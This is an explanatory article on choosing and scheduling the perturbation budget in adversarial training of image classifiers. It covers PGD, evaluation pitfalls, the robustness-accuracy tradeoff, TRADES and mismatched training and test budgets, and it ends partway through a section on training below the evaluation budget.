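# Choosing and scheduling the perturbation budget in adversarial training

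## What the perturbation budget is

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, harder to fool by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, often by changes too faint for a person to notice. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), caps the size of each alteration. Practitioners choose the budget before training starts, and their choice affects the model's accuracy on ordinary images as well as its accuracy under attack.

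Much of the evidence comes from three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in many more classes.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for model weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

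$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, x an input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change to the input, and L the loss. The inner maximization finds the permitted change to each input that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses.

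Epsilon appears only under the inner maximum, where it determines the set of changes the attacker can choose from. At ε = 0, the formula is ordinary training. With the weights fixed, raising ε can only increase the inner loss or leave it unchanged, because every change that was available before is still available. If the loss were near zero, no permitted change could fool the model, but this guarantee would not cover larger changes or changes of a different kind.

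### Norms and units

Whether a change is within ε depends on how its size is measured, and the two common measures behave quite differently. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so under an l-infinity limit the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). Digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight brightness levels, and a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. A colour pixel has three such values, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. All 3,072 may change by the full eight levels at once, each in its own direction. The permitted set is therefore a box around the original picture, although the literature calls it a ball.

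The l-2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l-2 budget limits the combined change across the picture. With a budget of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker could shift one value by about 127 levels or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. An l-2 budget cannot be converted directly into an l-infinity budget. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists the two side by side, from 2/255 and 0.125 up to 32/255 and 2.0, and follows custom in pairing 8/255 with 0.5, which it labels "medium".

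Changing one pixel by eight levels out of 255 does little harm, but the effects of such changes add up across an image. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the simplest case, a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The best l-infinity attack moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, which depends on the sign of its weight, and the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.1, a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by about 9.6, while the same change to only one value would shift it by about 0.003.

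The same l-infinity budget is written in several ways. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as 8 for CIFAR-10, others write 8/255, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used 0.031 and glossed it as 8/256. An evaluation can reach the wrong conclusion about a defence if the attack exceeds its budget. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), attacks that seemed to have broken one defence had used perturbations as large as 160/255, twenty times their 8/255 limit. The defence kept some of its robustness against attacks that stayed within the limit.

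### One step of PGD training

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so training relies on an approximation. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps and returns to the permitted ball after each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

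Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, with seven steps of size α = 2. The attack begins by adding random noise of up to 8 levels to each pixel value, which might take one value from 100 to 103. With the weights frozen, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value and keeps only its sign. If the sign stays positive, the value rises by two at each step, to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, nine levels from where it started, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays as long as the sign is positive. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. After seven steps, the program computes the loss on the altered pictures and updates the weights once, then repeats the process with new pictures and the updated model.

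Each weight update thus takes seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the learning, so people keep looking for faster attacks. The best known is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of length ε. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that this step lands near where PGD would, but at large budgets the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

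Danskin's theorem partly justifies the outer update, because it implies that the gradient computed at the worst-case input is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since common network components are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

### Training budget, evaluation budget and attack effort

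The training budget is the ε used to make the examples that the model learns from. The evaluation budget is the ε used by the attack that tests the trained model. Most papers set the two equal, but they can differ, as *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out for decision trees.

The budget ε sets the size of the ball, while the number and size of PGD's steps determine how thoroughly the attack searches it. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, trained and tested at ε = 8/255, classified 50.0% of test images correctly against a seven-step attack but only 45.8% against a twenty-step one, because the longer search found adversarial examples that the shorter one had missed. A high step count doesn't guarantee a strong attack, though. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*,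 observed that PGD's progress usually levels off after a few steps.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, 87.3% for that same CIFAR-10 model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing that exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so papers report the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the search missed one. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it means little unless the evaluation budget and the attack are reported with it.

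An input's margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier misclassify it. Some training methods use this margin directly. True robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs whose margin exceeds ε.

Upper bounds can be very loose when a model's gradients point PGD in useless directions, which makes the model look more robust than it is. This effect is called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues stress that the adversarial examples all still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed around the masking broke six of them completely and one in part. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

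Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step ones, or random guessing finding adversarial examples where gradients find none. Another sign is that attacks don't succeed more often when the evaluation budget grows. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting ballots, one network scored 0 under attack at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. Every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger, so the true score at 255/255 must also be 0, and the attack had failed. Passing such checks proves less than failing them, because the five usual signs do not catch every case, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

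PGD can give misleading results even when nobody has tried to obstruct it. Croce and Hein attributed this to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss it usually maximizes. A poorly chosen step size leaves the search stuck. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero when a model is extremely confident, and computer arithmetic can then round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the model's output scores by a positive constant can restore the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions.

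AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, runs four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 published models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The gap is smaller for ordinary adversarial training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured 53.58% under ten-step PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack for one CIFAR-10 model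 at 8/255. A five-point gain measured with PGD alone may therefore reflect no real gain in robustness. AutoAttack's figure is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, and RobustBench lists a lower one whenever someone finds a stronger attack.

Robust overfitting is the tendency of adversarially trained models to get worse under attack on test images late in training while still improving on the training images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that test error on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that did best under attack, recovers those eight points and let plain PGD training match nearly all the newer methods of the time. Beating only a baseline trained to the end is therefore very little evidence that a method is an improvement.

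### Where the customary budgets came from

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested models with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and released both models as a public challenge. Researchers commonly tested new attacks on these models, which helped make the two budgets standard. The MNIST budget is about 76 brightness levels, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. It is workable because the digits are almost pure black and white, and a black pixel raised by 0.3 is still darker than mid-grey.

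For a while the values varied. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 0.3 on MNIST, 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and only 0.005, a little over one brightness level, on a reduced version of ImageNet. One of the ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues broke was reported to be robust at 0.031. By early 2020 Rice and colleagues were using 4/255 on ImageNet, and later that year RobustBench ranked models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

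The stated reason for such values is that no permitted change should alter what the picture really shows. This rules out very large budgets but does not single out 8/255. Mądry and colleagues noted that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, and for some pictures a much smaller budget may already be too large. On the ballot images, changes were invisible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255, which is consistent with the usual choice of 8/255. Some work on medical images uses smaller budgets. *SORA* (2026) keeps 8/255 for most datasets but uses 3/255 for grey tissue images to avoid changing their true labels, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) works mainly at 4/255. The choice of l-2 values is even less settled. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) took 0.5 as fairly standard for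 CIFAR-10 and scaled it up roughly with image size for other datasets.

Researchers still disagree about whether 8/255 is sensible even on CIFAR-10. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls AutoAttack at that budget unrealistically strong, because simple detectors can spot nearly all the altered images. This objection has some force for a deployed system with a detector in front of it, but less if the attacker knows about the detector and works around it, as Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume. They also say that a suitable ε depends on the task, so an argument about CIFAR-10 can't settle it for X-rays or road signs.

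Mądry and colleagues used the same training budget for every picture throughout training, but the min-max objective also allows the budget to vary. A budget schedule changes ε during training, usually raising it from near zero to the target. A per-example budget gives each training picture its own ε, so that a picture close to the boundary between two classes can get a smaller ε than one far from it.

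## Why a larger training budget lowers clean accuracy

Suppose someone trains the same network several times, changing only the training budget, and plots each model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy at a fixed evaluation budget. The points form a curve. Ordinary training is at one end, with the highest clean accuracy and almost no robustness. As the training budget grows, robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls.

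### The measured curve

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, plotted this curve for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, as a baseline for per-example budgets. They trained at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 in steps of 1/255. Larger budgets lowered clean accuracy and improved robustness. The table compares ordinary training with training at 8/255 for two standard image networks, the second much wider than the first. The attack is PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255.

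| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, trained at 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.2% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 95.5% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.9% | 55.1% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 79.9% | 59.6% | 0.0% | 25.5% |

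Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 9 to 11 points on datasets with ten classes and by about 20 points with a hundred classes. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues trained with a budget of 16/255, which lowered clean accuracy by 25 points for a 50-layer network and 20 points for a 152-layer one.

Clean accuracy falls fairly steadily as the training budget grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, 89.6% at a training budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Each additional 1/255 lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points at first and 1.7 by the end. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used a different network and a single-step training attack, and reports similar accuracies of 89.0%, 85.7% and 79.8% at the same three budgets.

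Unusually high clean accuracy at a large budget can be a sign that the training has failed. In the 2025 measurements, a model trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 had 84.9% clean accuracy, five points more than the method just quoted, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was zero, compared with 42.4% for that method.

### A linear example

The cause is easiest to see in a linear classifier that separates two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, using 101 features. The features have mean vector μ in the first class and −μ in the second, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The entry of μ is 1 for one strong feature and 0.2 for each of the 100 weak features.

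The sign of the strong feature gives the right class 84.1% of the time. The sign of one weak feature is right 57.9% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 100 weak features is right 97.7% of the time, because the small signals add up while much of the noise cancels.

The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total, w·x. Counted in favour of the correct class, this score has mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of the weights. As in Zhao's weighted-sum example, the best l-infinity attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The answer is still right if the lowered score is above zero, which gives

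$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean accuracy.

To find the best weights for a given ε, first give each weight the same sign as its feature's mean, since the opposite sign can only lower the score. The numerator then becomes a sum of terms |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). A feature whose mean is no larger than ε cannot add anything to this sum, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to the reduced means:

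$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding: every mean shrinks by ε, and any mean smaller than ε becomes zero. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the same rule for Gaussian classes. Applied to the 101 features, it gives these results:

| Training budget | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at evaluation budget 0.2 |
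|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 98.7% | 64.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 98.4% | 70.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |

For the middle row, w·μ is 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9, ‖w‖₁ is 10.9 and ‖w‖₂ is about 1.35. Clean accuracy is Φ(2.9/1.35), or 98.4%. At an evaluation budget of 0.2, the attacker lowers the mean score by 2.18, to 0.72, so accuracy under attack is Φ(0.72/1.35), or about 70.4%.

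With ordinary training, the mean score is 5. An attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers it by 4.2, and 4.0 of that drop comes through the weak features. Training at 0.2 protects the model by making it ignore the weak features. But together those features could have classified 97.7% of unaltered inputs correctly. Without them, the model has only the strong feature, and clean accuracy drops to 84.1%.

Most of the loss occurs near a training budget of 0.2. The same formula gives 97.0% clean accuracy at a budget of 0.15 and 89.2% at 0.19. Between 0.2 and 1, accuracy stays constant because the classifier uses only the strong feature, and rescaling that feature's weight doesn't change any prediction. The drop is sharp because all the weak features have the same mean. If they had many different means, they would drop out one after another, which would fit the steadier decline on CIFAR-10.

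Tsipras and colleagues saw the same thresholding on real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. With a training budget of ε = 0.2, the classifier put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a cut-off set by ε. The sum of its absolute weights was 13.7, compared with 41.1 after ordinary training.

The result depends on the norm. An l-2 attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, so robust accuracy becomes Φ(w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε), and the same weights are best at every budget. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier does better for two equally common Gaussian classes of this kind, so there is no tradeoff. The tradeoff returns when one class is more common than the other, because the best boundary then shifts as ε grows. With three classes in a row, making up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, a classifier that never predicts the middle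 class can be more robust than the most accurate one, but its clean accuracy can't exceed 70%.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a related result for a nonlinear model, a two-layer convolutional network. Their artificial images have a few patches with a strong feature, like a cat's ears, and many patches with a faint one, like the texture of its fur. With ordinary training, the network mostly learns the faint features, while adversarial training suppresses them and reinforces the strong ones.

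A strong feature can be the wrong one to rely on. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear models trained on data with one feature that determines the label and another that only tends to accompany it, like the water behind water birds. When the accompanying feature separated the classes more easily, training on inputs with large l-infinity perturbations made the model depend on it more.

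### The argument that the tradeoff is inherent

The classifier in the linear example uses the true means, so more data would not improve it. The example does not rule out that another kind of classifier could avoid the tradeoff, but Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which no classifier can. Their inputs have one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and d weak Gaussian features, each with variance 1 and mean η in the direction of the correct class. Their argument has three premises.

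1. The weak features together almost determine the class. Averaging them gives more than 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, a mean of 0.03 is enough.
2. An attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse them. Subtracting 2η from a feature with mean η gives it mean −η, exactly as if it came from the other class. In the case of 10,000 features this takes a budget of only 0.06.
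3. The strong feature withstands any budget below 1, but it is sometimes wrong. It matches the label with probability p, say 95%.

Now consider an input whose strong feature points to one class and whose weak features point to the other. Without an attacker, this happens for the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and the classifier should trust the weak features. Under attack it happens for the 95% whose strong feature is right, and the classifier should trust the strong one. The two kinds of input look exactly alike, so no classifier can treat them differently. Any rule that gets more of the first kind right gets more of the second kind wrong. The resulting theorem states that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

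$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% at most 19%. Using only the strong feature gives 95% on both. These limits hold for every model and every amount of training data.

Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree over whether photographs at the usual budgets satisfy the second premise, which requires a permitted change to make the weak evidence indistinguishable from that of another class. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reply that researchers choose budgets that allow only changes too small for people to notice. A person is therefore an accurate and robust classifier, and large networks are flexible enough to represent something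 similar. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply, pointing out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models also use brittle features that people ignore. A classifier as robust as a person might then be no more accurate than a person.

### How much more data helps

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may still miss it because there are too few training examples, according to Raghunathan and colleagues. They show how adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse. Suppose a linear rule has two inputs, whose true coefficients are 1 and 0, and the original data carry no information about either coefficient. A training method that picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data sets both to 0, which is wrong for the first and right for the second. An extra example then shows that the two add up to 1. The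 smallest coefficients that fit are now 0.5 and 0.5, which improves the first estimate but worsens the second. The average error on test data rises if the second input has more than three times the variance of the first. Another example that separated the two coefficients would remove the error.

Adversarial training adds examples in much the same way, so by this explanation it should lower clean accuracy less as the dataset grows. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training did shrink as Raghunathan and colleagues used more labelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had reported the same pattern for a simple curve-fitting problem.

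*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* seems to report the opposite. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as the dataset grew. Both observations fit a result by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues describe. As data accumulate, the gap in clean accuracy first widens and then closes if the perturbations are small, but it remains even with infinite data if they are large enough to change the true label. Whether the tradeoff is inherent may therefore depend on the budget.

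Unlabelled images make this easier to test. In robust self-training, an ordinary model predicts labels for unlabelled images, and a second model then trains adversarially on these and the original labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 extra images and a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 91.8%, against 87.3% for plain adversarial training, and accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Given what Rice and colleagues found, early stopping might have produced part of the robust gain without extra images, but the gain in clean accuracy is harder to explain that way. However, an ordinary model given the same unlabelled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so a gap of 4.6 points remained.

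Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) added images generated by a diffusion model and improved both clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy reached 60.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A small network trained with generated data was more robust than one with sixteen times as many parameters trained without it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that AutoAttack accuracy improves much more slowly with computing power than ordinary accuracy does, and that extra generated data makes additional computing power considerably more effective.

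*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws using enough generated CIFAR-10 images that each model saw every image only once. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes the CIFAR-10 evidence as showing that robust accuracy rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. The budget is large enough to change what those images show, so more data can't help with them. The scaling studies mainly track robust accuracy, so they are better evidence that more data raises the whole accuracy curve than that clean accuracy would ever reach the level ordinary training gives.

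### TRADES and its weight β

The budget is not the only way to move along the curve. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may already misclassify the unaltered input (natural error), or it may classify the input correctly but with a decision boundary less than ε away (boundary error). Robust error is exactly the sum of the two. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

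$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the model's output. The first term penalizes wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalizes any difference between the outputs for an input and its worst permitted alteration, whether or not either answer is correct. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, and later papers usually call it β.

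One experiment varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while holding the training and evaluation budgets at 0.031, about 8/255. The attack was twenty-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Further increases gain steadily less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 11 points of robust accuracy and loses less than two points of clean accuracy, while going from 4 to 5 gains 0.4 points and loses 1.2. Eventually, robust accuracy stops improving. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that a smaller network was most robust at β = 9. At β = 15, its accuracy under PGD had fallen to 44.8%, and its clean accuracy was only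 72.8%.

Models trained with β at the low end of the range need to be evaluated with a stronger attack than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that small values of β sometimes produce gradient masking, including in one of six CIFAR-10 runs at β = 1. The upper rows of the table may therefore overstate robustness.

In a linear model, β and ε would have nearly the same effect. The worst permitted change shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, so a penalty proportional to that shift would depend on β and ε only through their product. They differ more in a deep network, where raising ε trains the model on inputs further from the originals, while raising β puts more weight on disagreements within the same distance. Neither makes the model robust to changes that alter the true class. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which inputs lie on a line and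 the correct label flips after every interval of length ε. A perfect classifier on this line has no natural error and 100% robust error. A very large β leads to a classifier that gives every input the same label and is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

Changing the loss can also improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On a wide network with a budget of 0.031, TRADES with β = 1 had 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, both slightly better than the 87.3% and 47.0% that Zhang and colleagues list for the model of Mądry and colleagues. With β = 6, clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9%, and accuracy under PGD was higher, at 56.6%. Early stopping might have given plain PGD training much of the same advantage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the loss.

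Mixing unaltered images into the training batches is a simpler way to trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy. With half of each batch unaltered and the rest attacked at 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues measured 84.7% clean accuracy and 37.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% when every image was attacked.

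## Training with a smaller or larger budget than the one tested

Training and testing with the same budget is standard practice whenever the type of attack is known in advance, according to *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022). When researchers adapt a pretrained model to a new task and want it to be robust, they still usually fix the training budget at the target throughout, commonly at 4/255 or 8/255, according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025).

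### The case for equal budgets

A test at budget ε measures robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, and training at the same ε minimizes an estimate of that error. A smaller training budget does not train the model to withstand perturbations whose size falls between the two budgets. A larger one trains it to withstand perturbations beyond those in the test, and lowers clean accuracy. Lower clean accuracy also affects robust error, because an image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as an error at every budget.

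However, training minimizes only an estimate of the test error. It averages the loss over a finite set of training images, and a low loss on them may not carry over to new images. The adversarial examples come from a short PGD run that can miss the worst perturbation, and if it does, a model trained nominally at 8/255 has learned to withstand somewhat less than that. Training also uses a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, and gradient descent may settle on poor weights. If any of these problems is serious, a different training budget could give a lower test error.

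Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) say in *CAT* that training with a uniformly large budget often does harm in practice. They note that it would do no harm if training could bring the robust error close to zero at any budget, because a model that withstands every change up to 16/255 also withstands every change up to 8/255.

### Overshooting on CIFAR-10

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) trained CIFAR-10 models with PGD at several l-infinity budgets and tested each one at a budget of eight. An image counted as robust only if the model withstood all 320 attacks on it. Ten were PGD runs against the model itself, and the rest were adversarial examples made against the 31 other models in the comparison.

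| Training budget | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 13.4% | 7.0% |

For a test at 8/255, doubling the training budget doesn't improve robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Splitting the robust error into natural and boundary error, as TRADES does, shows why robust accuracy barely changes. The model trained at 8/255 misclassifies 14.9% of images unaltered and another 38.7% under attack. The model trained at 16/255 misclassifies 31.1% unaltered and only another 22.8% under attack. It is much harder to fool on the images it classifies correctly, but it classifies so many fewer correctly that its total robust error is almost the same.

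The 0.4-point lead at 8/255 is too small to mean much. AutoAttack later lowered the measured robust accuracy of another model from the same study by 5.7 points, so either of these two could also score lower under a stronger attack. The differences at 16/255 and on clean images are much larger. Training at half the evaluation budget lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by ten points, and nothing suggests that a different attack would reverse that.

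Cheng and colleagues report a case where the network could fit a large budget. This helps rule out poor optimization as the cause of the result, since a network that cannot fit the budget will make errors everywhere. They trained a VGG-16, an older type of image network, on CIFAR-10 at three small budgets and measured its robust accuracy at 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 0.01, training images | Robust accuracy at 0.01, test images |
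|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 69.8% |
| 0.02 | 99.99% | 69.1% |
| 0.03 | 99.16% | 66.0% |

All three models are nearly perfect on the training images, but accuracy on new images falls as the training budget rises, and the gap between the two grows from 30 to 33 points. Cheng and colleagues connect this with a theoretical result by Yin and colleagues (2018), a lower bound on adversarial Rademacher complexity that grows with the budget. This complexity measures how easily a family of models can fit random labels under attack. Fitting the same 50,000 images at a larger radius would then be weaker evidence that a model will do well on new ones. The drop in accuracy on new images is still modest, at 0.7 points when the budget doubles and 3.8 when it triples.

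### A slightly larger budget

Neither study tried a training budget just above the evaluation budget, but *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried budgets 10% and 20% above the evaluation budget of 8/255. It evaluated the models with AutoAttack combined with another attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The last two columns are for models also trained on 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

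| Training method and budget | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Clean, extra images | Robust at 8/255, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 90.9% | 58.4% |
| PGD training, 8.8/255 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 58.7% |
| PGD training, 9.6/255 | 83.6% | 51.8% | 89.4% | 58.8% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.7% | 51.9% | 88.4% | 59.5% |

Without extra images, the largest budget gains one point of robust accuracy. Results for plain training at 8/255 varied by about 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real. With extra images, the gain shrinks to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. TRADES did not improve similarly at larger budgets, possibly because its weight β already sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. For plain PGD training, using a slightly larger budget than the one tested looks like another way to adjust that balance, and it gives about the same result.

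The short training attack may be part of the reason. If PGD misses some of the worst perturbations during training, a nominal budget of 9.6/255 could produce about the robustness intended at 8/255. These experiments do not test that explanation, and some evidence suggests that the strength of the training attack matters little. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) compared training with seven PGD steps of size 2 and with two steps of size 8, both at a budget of 8/255. The resulting models scored 47.2% and 46.2% against a 100-step attack.

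### The claim that half the budget is best

The same paper contains the best-known argument for training below the evaluation budget. Bilateral adversarial training moves the image a single step, from a random starting point, towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. It also moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, giving more to the classes with the lowest predicted probability.

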